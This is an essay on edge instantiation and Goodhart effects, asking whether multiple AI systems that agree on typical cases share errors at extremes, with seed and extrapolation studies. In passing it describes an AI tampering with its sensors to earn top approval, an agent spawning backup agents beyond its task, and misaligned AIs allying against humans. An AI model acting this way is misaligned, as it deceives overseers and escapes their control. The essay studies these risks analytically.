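# Do AI systems that agree on ordinary cases make the same errors at the extremes?

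## Edge instantiation and the argument from many optimisers

An optimiser is a system that searches possible outcomes for one that scores as high as possible on some measure. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) build optimisers to bring about things that people value, but nobody can write down human values in full, so the measure is always a stand-in. Edge instantiation occurs when an optimiser satisfies its stated goal with an extreme outcome that its designers did not intend and would reject. Most discussion of this problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals, concerns one very capable system. When several AI systems learn from similar data, they tend to agree about familiar cases. If each is slightly wrong about what people value, they might all make the same errors in unfamiliar cases, or each might make different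 ones. A compromise among them might or might not avoid the bad extremes.

The outcome space is the set of all outcomes that an optimiser could bring about or choose among. Training examples cover part of this space, called the typical region, and the extreme region lies far outside it. A proxy is the score that a system optimises, and the intended value is what people mean that score to track. If V(x) is the intended value of an outcome x and P(x) is its proxy score, the specification error at x is P(x) − V(x). When this error is large and positive, the proxy overrates the outcome. An optimiser of P tends to reach such outcomes because positive error raises the score just as well as real value does.

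### Why simple patches fail

In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesised that for most goals people might formalise or teach to advanced AI systems, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the outcome space that looks bizarre to a human observer. One of his examples draws on Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile and to train that goal on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the number of smiles is largest when each one is as small as possible, so a powerful optimiser would fill space with molecular smiley faces. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value.

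His other example shows how repairs can fail. An artificial agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, because its score rises with the amount of water. The designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to do the moving. The designer then changes the goal to score 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. No outcome can now score above 1, but the agent may still choose an extreme strategy, because it maximises expected score and is uncertain whether the cauldron will stay full. If adding four buckets and shutting down gives a 99.9% chance of success, and building many backup agents to refill the cauldron gives 99.99%, the agent will build the backups.

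One could go further and ask only for a plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also meets that standard, and any step inside the agent that ranks candidate plans by some other criterion may then favour the flood. Yudkowsky expects patches to fail because the agent's process has many steps, and a ranking at any of them can bring the extreme back. These are thought experiments, and he claims only that the problem resists simple repairs, not that it has no solution. One way out he lists is a "full coverage" agent, whose goals include everything people care about, so that no variable they value is left unconstrained.

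### When a good proxy stops being good

Edge instantiation is related to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the law, two of which are relevant here. In the milder one, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus noise. The top-scoring option's score is partly due to chance, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. Someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for this.

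Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks value in the typical region but not in the extreme region. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, since an optimiser can behave well up to some level of power and then change sharply with little warning. The proxy's past record can't be used to estimate how much to discount it at the extremes, because that record comes from the region where the proxy worked.

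In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur relative to moderate ones. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation of the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long tails make harm more likely. A measure's average accuracy is therefore not enough to show that it is safe to optimise.

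### Rare inputs and extreme outcomes

Rare inputs and extreme outcomes both involve distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now encounters. People often confuse the two, but they differ in what determines how often the error matters. Rare inputs happen to a system, as when a camera is used in thick fog or a medical model is applied to an unusual patient, whereas extreme outcomes are ones an optimiser searches for.

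Suppose a scoring model badly overrates one outcome in a million. If outcomes arrive at random, the error turns up once in a million cases and does little harm on average. But suppose an optimiser draws a million outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the draw includes at least one overrated outcome is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and if the error is large enough the optimiser will pick it. A search that follows the score uphill could need far fewer steps. The rarity of an error therefore limits its harm when outcomes arrive at random, but hardly protects against an optimiser. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the smiles when he argues that the trouble is a search that leads systematically to the edge, not an ambiguity in "smile" and a random reading that happened to surprise its author.

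Two systems can misread the same foggy picture and still favour quite different outcomes when they optimise, and systems that make unrelated mistakes on inputs can still give their highest score to the same outcome. Evidence that several systems fail on the same inputs is therefore only indirect evidence of how they will behave as optimisers.

### The compromise argument

If one agent with full coverage is too hard to build, perhaps many agents with partial coverage will be enough.

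1. Many optimisers will exist, and none will be strong enough to impose its preferred outcome on the rest.
2. Each will have slightly wrong values: its proxy will sit close to human values in the typical region and depart from them somewhere beyond it.
3. The errors will differ, so an outcome that one proxy hugely overrates will get no such score from the others.
4. The optimisers will have to compromise on outcomes that all or most of them find acceptable.

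These premises are supposed to imply that no single error reaches its extreme and that the world stays near outcomes people would recognise as good.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. System i's proxy can be written as Pᵢ(x) = V(x) + S(x) + eᵢ(x), where S is the shared error, the part of the specification error that the systems have in common at the same outcome, and eᵢ is the individual error, the part peculiar to system i. The argument requires S to be small at extreme outcomes.

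*Value is Fragile*, an essay Yudkowsky published in January 2009, helps illustrate why several flawed optimisers might check one another's errors. He imagined minds that have almost all human values but lack one component. One lacks boredom and repeats a single optimal experience forever. Another has the feeling of making discoveries but does not care whether they are real. A third makes real discoveries but does not value anyone's experiencing them. "A single blow and all value shatters", he wrote, while granting that not every blow would do this. If each of these three minds had a veto, the two that retain boredom would block the endless repetition, the two that care about real discoveries would block the false ones, and the two that value experience would block discoveries nobody experiences. Any outcome that all three accepted would have every component. But if all three lacked boredom,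 none would block the repetition. The essay itself considers one goal system at a time and draws the opposite conclusion. It argues against relaxing human control over the future, because a future without detailed inheritance from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth.

The compromise argument has no standard source. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reports that people often expect a "multipolar" world, one with several centres of power, to reduce the danger of slightly wrong values. He does not yet see a strong explanation of why it would. One explanation he considers is that rivals keep each other from reaching the last few percent of what they could achieve, and that only this last stretch is dangerous. But he cannot find a convincing example, and he notes that the most an agent can get was always relative to its options.

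The closest thing to a developed case for diversity is Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, which considers power holders who differ about as much as two randomly selected living humans. It estimates that the best number of power holders is roughly 10⁴ to 10⁶, weighing the gains from moral trade and better reflection against the risk of conflict. Because the argument assumes disagreements within the human range, it does not cover the case where every party is wrong by human standards.

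### Where the premises come under attack

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long list of gaps in the standard case for AI risk, Katja Grace (2022) does not make the compromise argument, but she defends its second premise with some force. She argues that human values cover a range, since people would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, and that a future run by an AI with values inside that range would be no worse in expectation than one run by other humans. She thinks incentives in the environment can also keep a wider range of values in line, as society does with most badly disposed people, which is close to the idea that surrounding agents restrain each other. She also doubts that value is fragile in the relevant sense. She compares leaving boredom out of human values to leaving the nose off a face, a mistake that someone drawing from memory might make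 but that image generators trained on many faces almost never make.

The reply by Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, turns on two meanings of "slightly wrong". Suppose the proxy differs from the true value by at most ε at every outcome. Let a be the outcome that maximises the proxy P, and b the one that maximises the true value V. Then

V(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε,

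so the optimiser loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. Small errors of this sort really are harmless, and *On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion about a maximiser of the right value plus a small wrong one. The errors that Jenner and Treutlein expect are of another sort: nearly nil in cases that humans can easily judge and enormous somewhere else. Their main example is an AI that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine. A score learned from human approval could be right about ordinary situations and still give the tampering top marks. As for faces, producing more samples like the training pictures is a different task from finding the image that a face detector scores highest, and in 2022 they observed that the winner of such a search was not a face.

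Grace's evidence comes from typical cases. This seems to me the better part of the argument, or at least the part that applies to optimisers.

 She is right, though, that the question is quantitative, and nobody in this exchange measured how large the far errors are.

The best-known picture of how errors might differ comes from the writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith (2024) quotes at length in *An even deeper atheism*. Moral systems all learned from the same everyday cases, so they agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Alexander compares them to train lines that share a track across the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and then end in Richmond or Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Utilitarianism, followed far enough, leads to a universe of drugged rats, and religious morality leads to endless songs of praise inside giant jewelled cubes. There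 is some reason to expect the same of AI systems because of underspecification, which means that training can return many models that are equally good on familiar held-out cases but different elsewhere. Competition could instead make different starting errors converge. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge described in December 2025 the worry that fierce competition among AIs would strip out whatever values they began with and leave them all maximising power and resources.

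A simpler objection to the premise that optimisers must compromise is that they could divide the world instead. Carlsmith pictures one agent making staples and another making thumb-tacks, each in its own territory, and asks how much better that is than paperclips everywhere. Optimisers could also strike a bargain that leaves humans out, as *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues AIs with conflicting goals would. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange ends would be no help to humans. It grants that if one AI in ten were good, the good ones might secure a tenth of the universe for people, but holds that developers are nowhere near that rate.

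A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that ordinary population growth also fills the world with agents who do not share one's values, yet hardly anyone thinks it makes those already alive worse off. The commenter concedes that the comparison fails if AIs form a natural coalition against humans. The comparison also assumes that the agents' values leave room for trade with people, which is close to what is in dispute.

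### Three patterns at the extremes

Suppose first that every system ranks the same wrong outcome highest. Any compromise rule that respects unanimous preferences will then select that outcome, however many systems there are. Their agreement might even reassure an observer who mistook it for evidence that the outcome was right.

The compromise argument works only if the systems favour different wrong outcomes, as Alexander's moral systems do, and even then two more conditions must hold. First, the systems must have to settle on one shared outcome, or each will take a share of the world and go to its own extreme. Second, the rule for combining their preferences must be suitable. Suppose an ordinary good outcome scores 10 with each of three systems, and an extreme outcome scores 100 with one and 0 with the other two. The extreme outcome wins if the scores are averaged, with a mean of about 33,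 but is excluded if any system can veto an outcome it scores below 10. When both conditions hold, the intended value V is what the proxies have in common, and compromise can recover much of it.

The remaining possibility is that the optimisers make the same kind of error but differ in the details. Several optimisers might all overrate tiny smiling faces, for example, and disagree about the shape of the mouth or the material. Carlsmith's variants of classical utilitarianism, each with its own formula for optimal pleasure, have this structure, and so would a group of AIs that all reward tampered sensors but prefer different pictures on the screen. Someone who compared their favourite outcomes would find that no two matched, and might conclude that the errors differ as the argument requires. A compromise among the optimisers would settle the shape of the mouth. Whether it would also preserve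 an ordinary good world depends on how each optimiser ranks that world against its rivals' extremes. If every one of them prefers a rival's version of the smiling faces to a world of living people, none has a reason to bargain for the people.

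## Why agreement on ordinary cases leaves the extremes open

The compromise argument works only if the optimisers' errors differ at extreme outcomes. Two systems can differ there even if they agree on everything in their training data, as a small worked example can show.

### Two systems that agree exactly

Suppose every outcome has a feature a, which runs from 0 to 10, and a feature b, which runs from 0 to 100. The intended value is V = a + 5 − (b − 1)², so people want a to be as high as possible and b to stay close to 1. In every training example b happens to equal 1, so the examples show only that an outcome is worth a + 5.

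System 1 learns the score a + 4.8 + 0.2b, and system 2 learns a + 5.3 − 0.3b. In every training case b = 1, so both formulas give the intended value, a + 5. The two systems will also agree on any number of held-out cases with b = 1.

When each system can choose from the whole outcome space, both set a to 10. System 1 gains 0.2 for every unit of b, so it chooses b = 100, while system 2 loses 0.3 for every unit, so it chooses b = 0.

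| Outcome | True value | System 1's score | System 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 1 (best possible) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| a = 10, b = 100 (system 1's choice) | −9,786 | 34.8 | −14.7 |
| a = 10, b = 0 (system 2's choice) | 14 | 14.8 | 15.3 |

System 1's choice is disastrous and system 2's is nearly ideal, but both systems missed the same squared penalty. System 2 does little harm only because b cannot fall below 0, which is one unit from the training value. If b could fall to −100, system 2 would choose −100, and the true value would be 15 − 101², or −10,186. The harm depends on how far the possible outcomes extend in the direction of a system's error.

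Subtracting V from each score gives the specification errors, which are (b − 1)² + 0.2(b − 1) for system 1 and (b − 1)² − 0.3(b − 1) for system 2. The natural way to split them is to count the squared term as shared error and the rest as individual. At b = 100 the shared error is 9,801, while the individual errors are only 19.8 and −29.7. Yet the individual errors decide where each system goes. The shared error exactly cancels the penalty in V, which leaves both systems with no information about b, and any slight slope is then enough to send an optimiser to one end or the other. (What a combination of the two systems would choose is a question for a later section.)

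The slope can depend on chance, through the values the weights start with. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error on the examples. Because b is always 1, the weight on b and the constant term are always adjusted by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training stops when the two add up to 5. If the constant starts 4.6 above the weight on b, training ends with a constant of 4.8 and a weight of 0.2, which is system 1. If it starts 5.6 above, training ends with 5.3 and −0.3, which is system 2.

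More examples with b = 1 would change nothing. Adding a single example with b = 2, worth a + 4, would make the straight-line score slope downwards, and the optimiser would choose b = 0. Adding a single example with b = 0 instead, also worth a + 4, would make the score slope upwards, and the optimiser would choose b = 100. The training data would need examples with at least two values of b other than 1 to show that a straight line is the wrong shape.

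### When agreement is strong but imperfect

Real systems rarely agree exactly, even on familiar cases. Partial disagreement also separates the outcomes they rank highest, though less sharply. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives everyday examples of this effect. Height helps in basketball, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and do not play professionally. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. Sometimes too much of a good quality is harmful, as when great height reduces agility, but Lewis doubted that this could explain every case.

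His general explanation is that other factors matter too. Suppose wealth depended equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two were independent. Among ten people four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, probably none is even two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness. But for every ten people that intelligent, there are about 500 who are three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and some of those may well be very conscientious. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group and is not the most intelligent.

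The same reasoning applies to two systems that score the same outcomes. Suppose both sets of scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, correlate at r = 0.9, and are measured in standard deviations from their means. If system 1 gives an outcome the score x, system 2 gives it 0.9x on average. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the average highest score in n random draws as about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, or about 3.24 for 1,000 outcomes. System 2's average score for system 1's highest-scoring outcome is then about 2.92, while its own highest score also averages 3.24, so the two systems often give their highest scores to different outcomes. With only two outcomes, the probability that both systems score the same one higher is ½ + arcsin(0.9)/π, or about 86%. The probability that they share a highest-scoring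 outcome falls towards zero as the number of outcomes grows.

For standardised normal scores, the multiplier is the correlation r, but Lewis calls it R-square, which is the share of variance that one variable explains in the other. In his example, four standard deviations on one measure predict two on the other, so the correlation must be 0.5, and one measure explains a quarter of the variance in the other, not half.

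This kind of divergence causes only a small loss, about a third of a standard deviation on system 2's scale when system 1 chooses the outcome. If the search covers a million outcomes, system 1's top-scoring outcome averages about 4.87 on its own scale, and system 2's average score for it rises to about 4.38. The gap grows to half a standard deviation, but system 2's score is still far above the highest score expected among a thousand outcomes. Two optimisers related in this way would have little need to compromise.

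But the calculation assumes that the correlation of 0.9 holds over all the outcomes searched, including the most extreme. In the two-feature example, the correlation on training cases is 1, yet we can't infer from it how the systems compare at b = 100. The difference between these two cases resembles the one between regressional and extremal Goodhart, except that it concerns two systems rather than a proxy and its target.

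### Happiness and moral theories

Scott Alexander's train map, on which moral systems share a track through ordinary cases and then separate, comes from *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), which builds on Lewis's post. The essay begins with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. The measures still agree on easy cases, such as a healthy millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain.

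A child learns the word "happy" from cases like these, which don't determine which of the measures the word refers to. If someone later asks her whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, she will still have an opinion, and Alexander guesses that it depends on random variation in how she started out. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they have different concepts of it. The child's first impressions play the same role as the starting weights of the two-feature systems.

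Alexander doubts that diverging tails accurately describe how moral theories differ. People with the strongest grips still have fairly strong arms, but Alexander writes that a religious believer would find a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue "completely abominable". This matters for the compromise argument because Lewis's two systems rate each other's favourites very highly, so neither has much reason to resist. The moral theories Alexander describes would rank each other's favourites below the ordinary world, so an optimiser with such preferences would have a reason to hold out for something ordinary.

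Alexander finds the same conflict within himself: his intuitions tell him to follow several of the lines at once, so he is repelled by any destination that fits one of them perfectly. A single learner that kept several criteria might also reject every extreme, although nothing in ordinary training requires it to keep them. The essay illustrates how values could diverge but does not measure whether those of AI systems do. Human moral theories also have explicit principles that their defenders have deliberately followed to their conclusions, and a trained system may not have principles that explicit.

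### Underspecification

The two-feature example is a small case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports the problem in many kinds of model. A training process that responds only to performance on familiar cases picks arbitrarily among the predictors that do equally well on them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a classifier that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could use either the animal or the background to tell cows from camels and be right about every one of these pictures. The two methods give different answers only when a picture shows, say, a cow in a desert.

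D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another cause of failure, in which relying on the wrong feature improves a model's fit to the training data. One classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks were informative in the training data, so any model that fits those data as well as possible ought to use them. Every copy should therefore share this defect, whereas underspecification can produce different errors in different copies.

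D'Amour and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the two-feature case. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate and an average infectious period. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the infectious period. Early data determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits a transmission rate of 0.7 with an infectious period of 2 days as well as it fits a rate of 0.3 with a period of 10 days. The model then predicts that about 4.5% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues showed two fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The starting guess for the infectious period determined which fit the procedure returned.

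In their image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. On held-out ImageNet photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on the labels of 16% of the ordinary photographs, but 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection showing familiar kinds of object in unusual settings.

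These figures also set a minimum for how often the copies made the same mistake. The copies labeled 25.9% of the ObjectNet images correctly, yet a typical pair gave the same label to 49.1%. Even if both members of a pair were right about exactly the same images, they must have given the same wrong label to at least 23% of the collection. The same subtraction gives 8% for ordinary photographs. So the copies disagreed more often on less familiar images, and the minimum rate of identical mistakes was also higher. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier trained on far more data. Its copies disagreed on only 25% of ObjectNet images, but the minimum rate of identical mistakes was again about 23%. Those copies all started from one pretrained model, which may explain some of their similarity.

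The paper comes closest to optimisation in its mathematical analysis of a simplified neural network. D'Amour and colleagues constructed a small shift in the inputs, aimed at one trained network, that roughly tripled its error. The same shift barely affected another network that was equally accurate on ordinary inputs but had different random features. This supports the idea that flawed systems have separate weak points, at least for simplified networks like these.

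When a task is underspecified, several solutions fit the training data, but training may find some much more often than others. Lee and colleagues point out that training several models separately does not remove the bias towards simple solutions, because each model has it. For example, all of them might tell cows from camels by the background. To get solutions that relied on different features, Lee and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalised the solutions for making related predictions on unlabelled images. The number of ways a system could go wrong is therefore a poor guide to how varied real systems' errors will be.

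### Changing only the random seed

More recent studies have repeated the seed experiment with language and speech models. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable from run to run, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. Models this small do no better than chance on some of the tests, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

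*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how five of the ten runs at each size predicted the next word or word fragment. It measured the difference between the runs' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two runs assign identical probabilities. Up to about step 256 of training, the runs grew more alike as they learned to reproduce overall word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions became much less alike, even though every run kept improving. Runs of the larger models then slowly grew more alike again, while runs of the smallest hardly did.

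The runs converged much more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. For rare words, they ended training further apart than they began, partly because untrained models all spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary and so start out similar before learning anything. Still, agreement was weak even though rare words are only scarce in the training data, not absent from it. If the larger models' tendency to reconverge continues with size, bigger systems with different seeds may agree over a wider range of cases, though they could agree on mistakes as well as on right answers.

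Seeds can also affect what a model learns later. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) gave the ten 410-million-parameter runs the same further training on text that stated every single-step fact about invented people, cities and countries. The models then answered two-step questions about people whose facts they had seen separately but had never had to combine. Accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across these ten runs, and from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten runs with 160 million parameters.

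Most of Yang and Park's evidence comes from 278 much smaller models that learned geometric relations among 5,175 cities. Their final pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts its training text, all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then taught the models a new task using questions whose cities all came from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and tested them on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Fifteen models reached 0.30, and 2 of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as a random selection of 27 would contain. Because 216 of the 278 models fell into the lowest accuracy tier, someone who trained a handful of them in the hope that one would correct the others would usually have found that they all failed.

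Yang and Park traced the differences to the models' internal representations of the cities. When they trained a poor model to copy a good one's representation, its accuracy on the mixed questions rose to about 0.28. When they trained it to copy the good model's predictions on ordinary text, the two models' agreement on the next token rose from 81% to about 84%, but the poor model's accuracy on the mixed questions stayed near the bottom. The poor model could match the good one on most familiar text and still lack the structure that the new cases required.

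A study of speech recognition suggests that the variety of training data may matter more than the amount. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times using 460 hours of clean audiobook speech. Every run began from identical weights, so the random seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobook speech, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, which contains recordings from outside the training domain, they differed by as much as 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error there.

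Ginjala and colleagues focused on how unequally the runs treated different groups of speakers. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech multiplied the seed's effect on this inequality by 1.37. Increasing it to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the effect but did not remove it. These results roughly fit the two-feature example, since more cases with b = 1 give a system no information about b. But the step to 960 hours changed both the amount and the variety of the data, and a smaller test meant to separate their effects was inconclusive.

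Guarantees about the worst case can vary even more between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies proofs that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. Across ten seeds, the rate at which such proofs succeeded had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. The paper compares this with the 0.1% standard deviation that earlier work found in ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds. The two figures come from different tasks, so their ratio does not show exactly how much more the guarantees vary. Still, worst-case behaviour is closer than average accuracy to what an optimiser exploits. Seeds also matter for reward models, which score outputs that another model learns to improve.

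### From seeds to developers

Nearly all of these experiments tested models on unfamiliar inputs, and none let a trained system search for the outcome it scored highest. They also held the training data, the architecture and the training method fixed. Developers differ in all three, so the spread between developers may be at least as large as the spread between seeds. Seed studies cannot establish this, because an error that appears in every run adds nothing to the spread. Such an error might come from the data, which other developers may also use, or from a design choice specific to one developer, and training more seeds would not show which.

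A difference in accuracy is also weak evidence of whether two runs make the same mistakes. The best and worst of Yang and Park's ten larger language models answered 54% and 30% of the two-step questions correctly. If the stronger model was right wherever the weaker one was, both failed on 46% of the questions. If their correct answers overlapped as little as possible, both failed on only 16%. The accuracy figures are consistent with both cases, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to use one system to catch another's errors.

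Comparing models from different developers directly requires other methods. Fehlauer and colleagues compared probabilities over a shared list of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. They suggest that converting the probabilities to whole words or bytes might allow comparisons between model families that divide text differently and so have no shared list. The models in the public suite are also small, with at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter runs, but the intermediate versions of those runs remain unavailable. Yang and Park say they do not know whether their results hold in larger pretraining runs.

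## How neural networks extrapolate beyond their training data

Retraining a model with new random seeds shows how much its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs varies, but not where that behaviour comes from or why some errors appear in every run. Part of the explanation is that a network still computes a score for an input far from all its training examples, and its design and training determine that score.

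### Straight lines beyond the data

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one layer of these units and its score is a weighted sum of their outputs. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, the input at distance t is tv, and unit i's total is t(wᵢ·v) + bᵢ. Here wᵢ is the unit's list of weights, bᵢ is its bias, and wᵢ·v measures how closely the weights line up with v.

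As t grows, t(wᵢ·v) outweighs the bias bᵢ. Once t exceeds |bᵢ|/|wᵢ·v|, their sum can't change sign again, so the unit either stays at 0 or rises at a constant rate. When t is past this point for every unit, the score is a sum of straight lines, so it is a straight line too. Its slope is the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ·v) over the units that stay on, where aᵢ is the weight the score gives to unit i. The same reasoning applies to each further layer.

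Along any direction away from the training data, a ReLU network's predictions must eventually follow a straight line, but that line could begin very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it tends to begin much sooner. They analysed two-layer ReLU networks in an idealised limit, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, and proved that the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In their experiments on real networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variance in predictions outside the training range.

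The training examples near the boundary largely determine the slope of a network's extrapolation. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point the network predicts roughly 6x − 9. Its prediction is too low by about (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. A copy trained with another seed learns from the same examples near 3, so it extrapolates at much the same slope and makes much the same error. If the target continues in a straight line, the copies are all right. For example, a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero extrapolates |x| with almost no error.

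Errors of this kind can make a compromise fail even where the data are plentiful. Suppose the intended value of some feature a is 10a − a², which peaks at a = 5, and the training examples run from 0 to 4. At a = 4 the value is 24 and rises by 2 per unit. A ReLU network that continued this line would score a = 10 at 36, when the true value there is 0. Every copy of the network would score a = 10 above the real optimum, so a compromise among the copies would not correct the error.

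### Directions the data did not cover

Training examples can determine a network's slope only in the directions along which the examples vary. Xu and colleagues tested this with linear target functions, the easiest case for a ReLU network. The networks extrapolated well when the training inputs lay in every direction around the origin. When one feature had the same value in every training input, their errors outside the training data were much larger.

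The rule for updating the weights explains the difference. Each example changes a unit's weight on a feature by the change it makes to the bias, multiplied by the feature's value. If the feature is always 1, as b was in the two-feature example, its weight changes by the same amount as the bias. If the feature is always 0, no example changes its weight, so the slope in that direction depends on the starting weights. Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would pull that weight towards zero.

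Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use a formula from earlier theory that separates what copies share from what they do not. For an infinitely wide network trained to convergence, the score at a new input x is

f(x) = K(x)·Y + [f₀(x) − K(x)·F₀].

Here Y is the list of training targets, f₀ is the network before training and F₀ is the list of its outputs on the training inputs. K(x) is a list of weights that depends on the new input x, the training inputs and the architecture, but not on the seed.

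At a training input the bracket is zero, so every copy gives the right answer. Elsewhere its two terms need not cancel. The bracket averages to zero over random starts, so K(x)·Y − V(x) is the error all copies share, and the bracket is each copy's individual error. Copies should therefore extrapolate alike in directions that varied in training, where the examples can correct the random start, but may differ in directions that did not vary. Those differences can grow with distance, because the output of an untrained ReLU network also becomes linear far out.

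### Designs that level off

Networks built from other types of unit extrapolate differently. The output of a sigmoid or tanh unit has an upper and a lower limit, and *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks of such units approach a constant exponentially fast as the input grows. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side of that range and 23 on the other.

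GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in many language models. A single GELU unit rises on one side and flattens on the other, but a network usually contains units that rise in each direction. In Rocha and colleagues' tests, 14 of 15 GELU networks kept growing in both directions. One of them returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target was 40,000.

A single design choice can also change how a network extrapolates. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a fixed average and spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the average output over random starting weights within a finite bound for every input. Without that step, the average output grows without limit for some training sets.

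Ziomek and colleagues also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On held-out proteins of that size, networks with layer normalisation explained about 60% of the variance, and networks without it explained about 58%. On larger proteins, those with layer normalisation explained 50% and those without it 31%. Two developers with the same data could therefore build systems that look equally good on familiar cases but extrapolate quite differently. Layer normalisation bounds a network's outputs but does not make them correct, and Ziomek and colleagues note that continuing a trend is sometimes the right prediction.

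### Falling back to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that when networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as images, their predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess available without using the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a model trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, it is the average target value in the training data.

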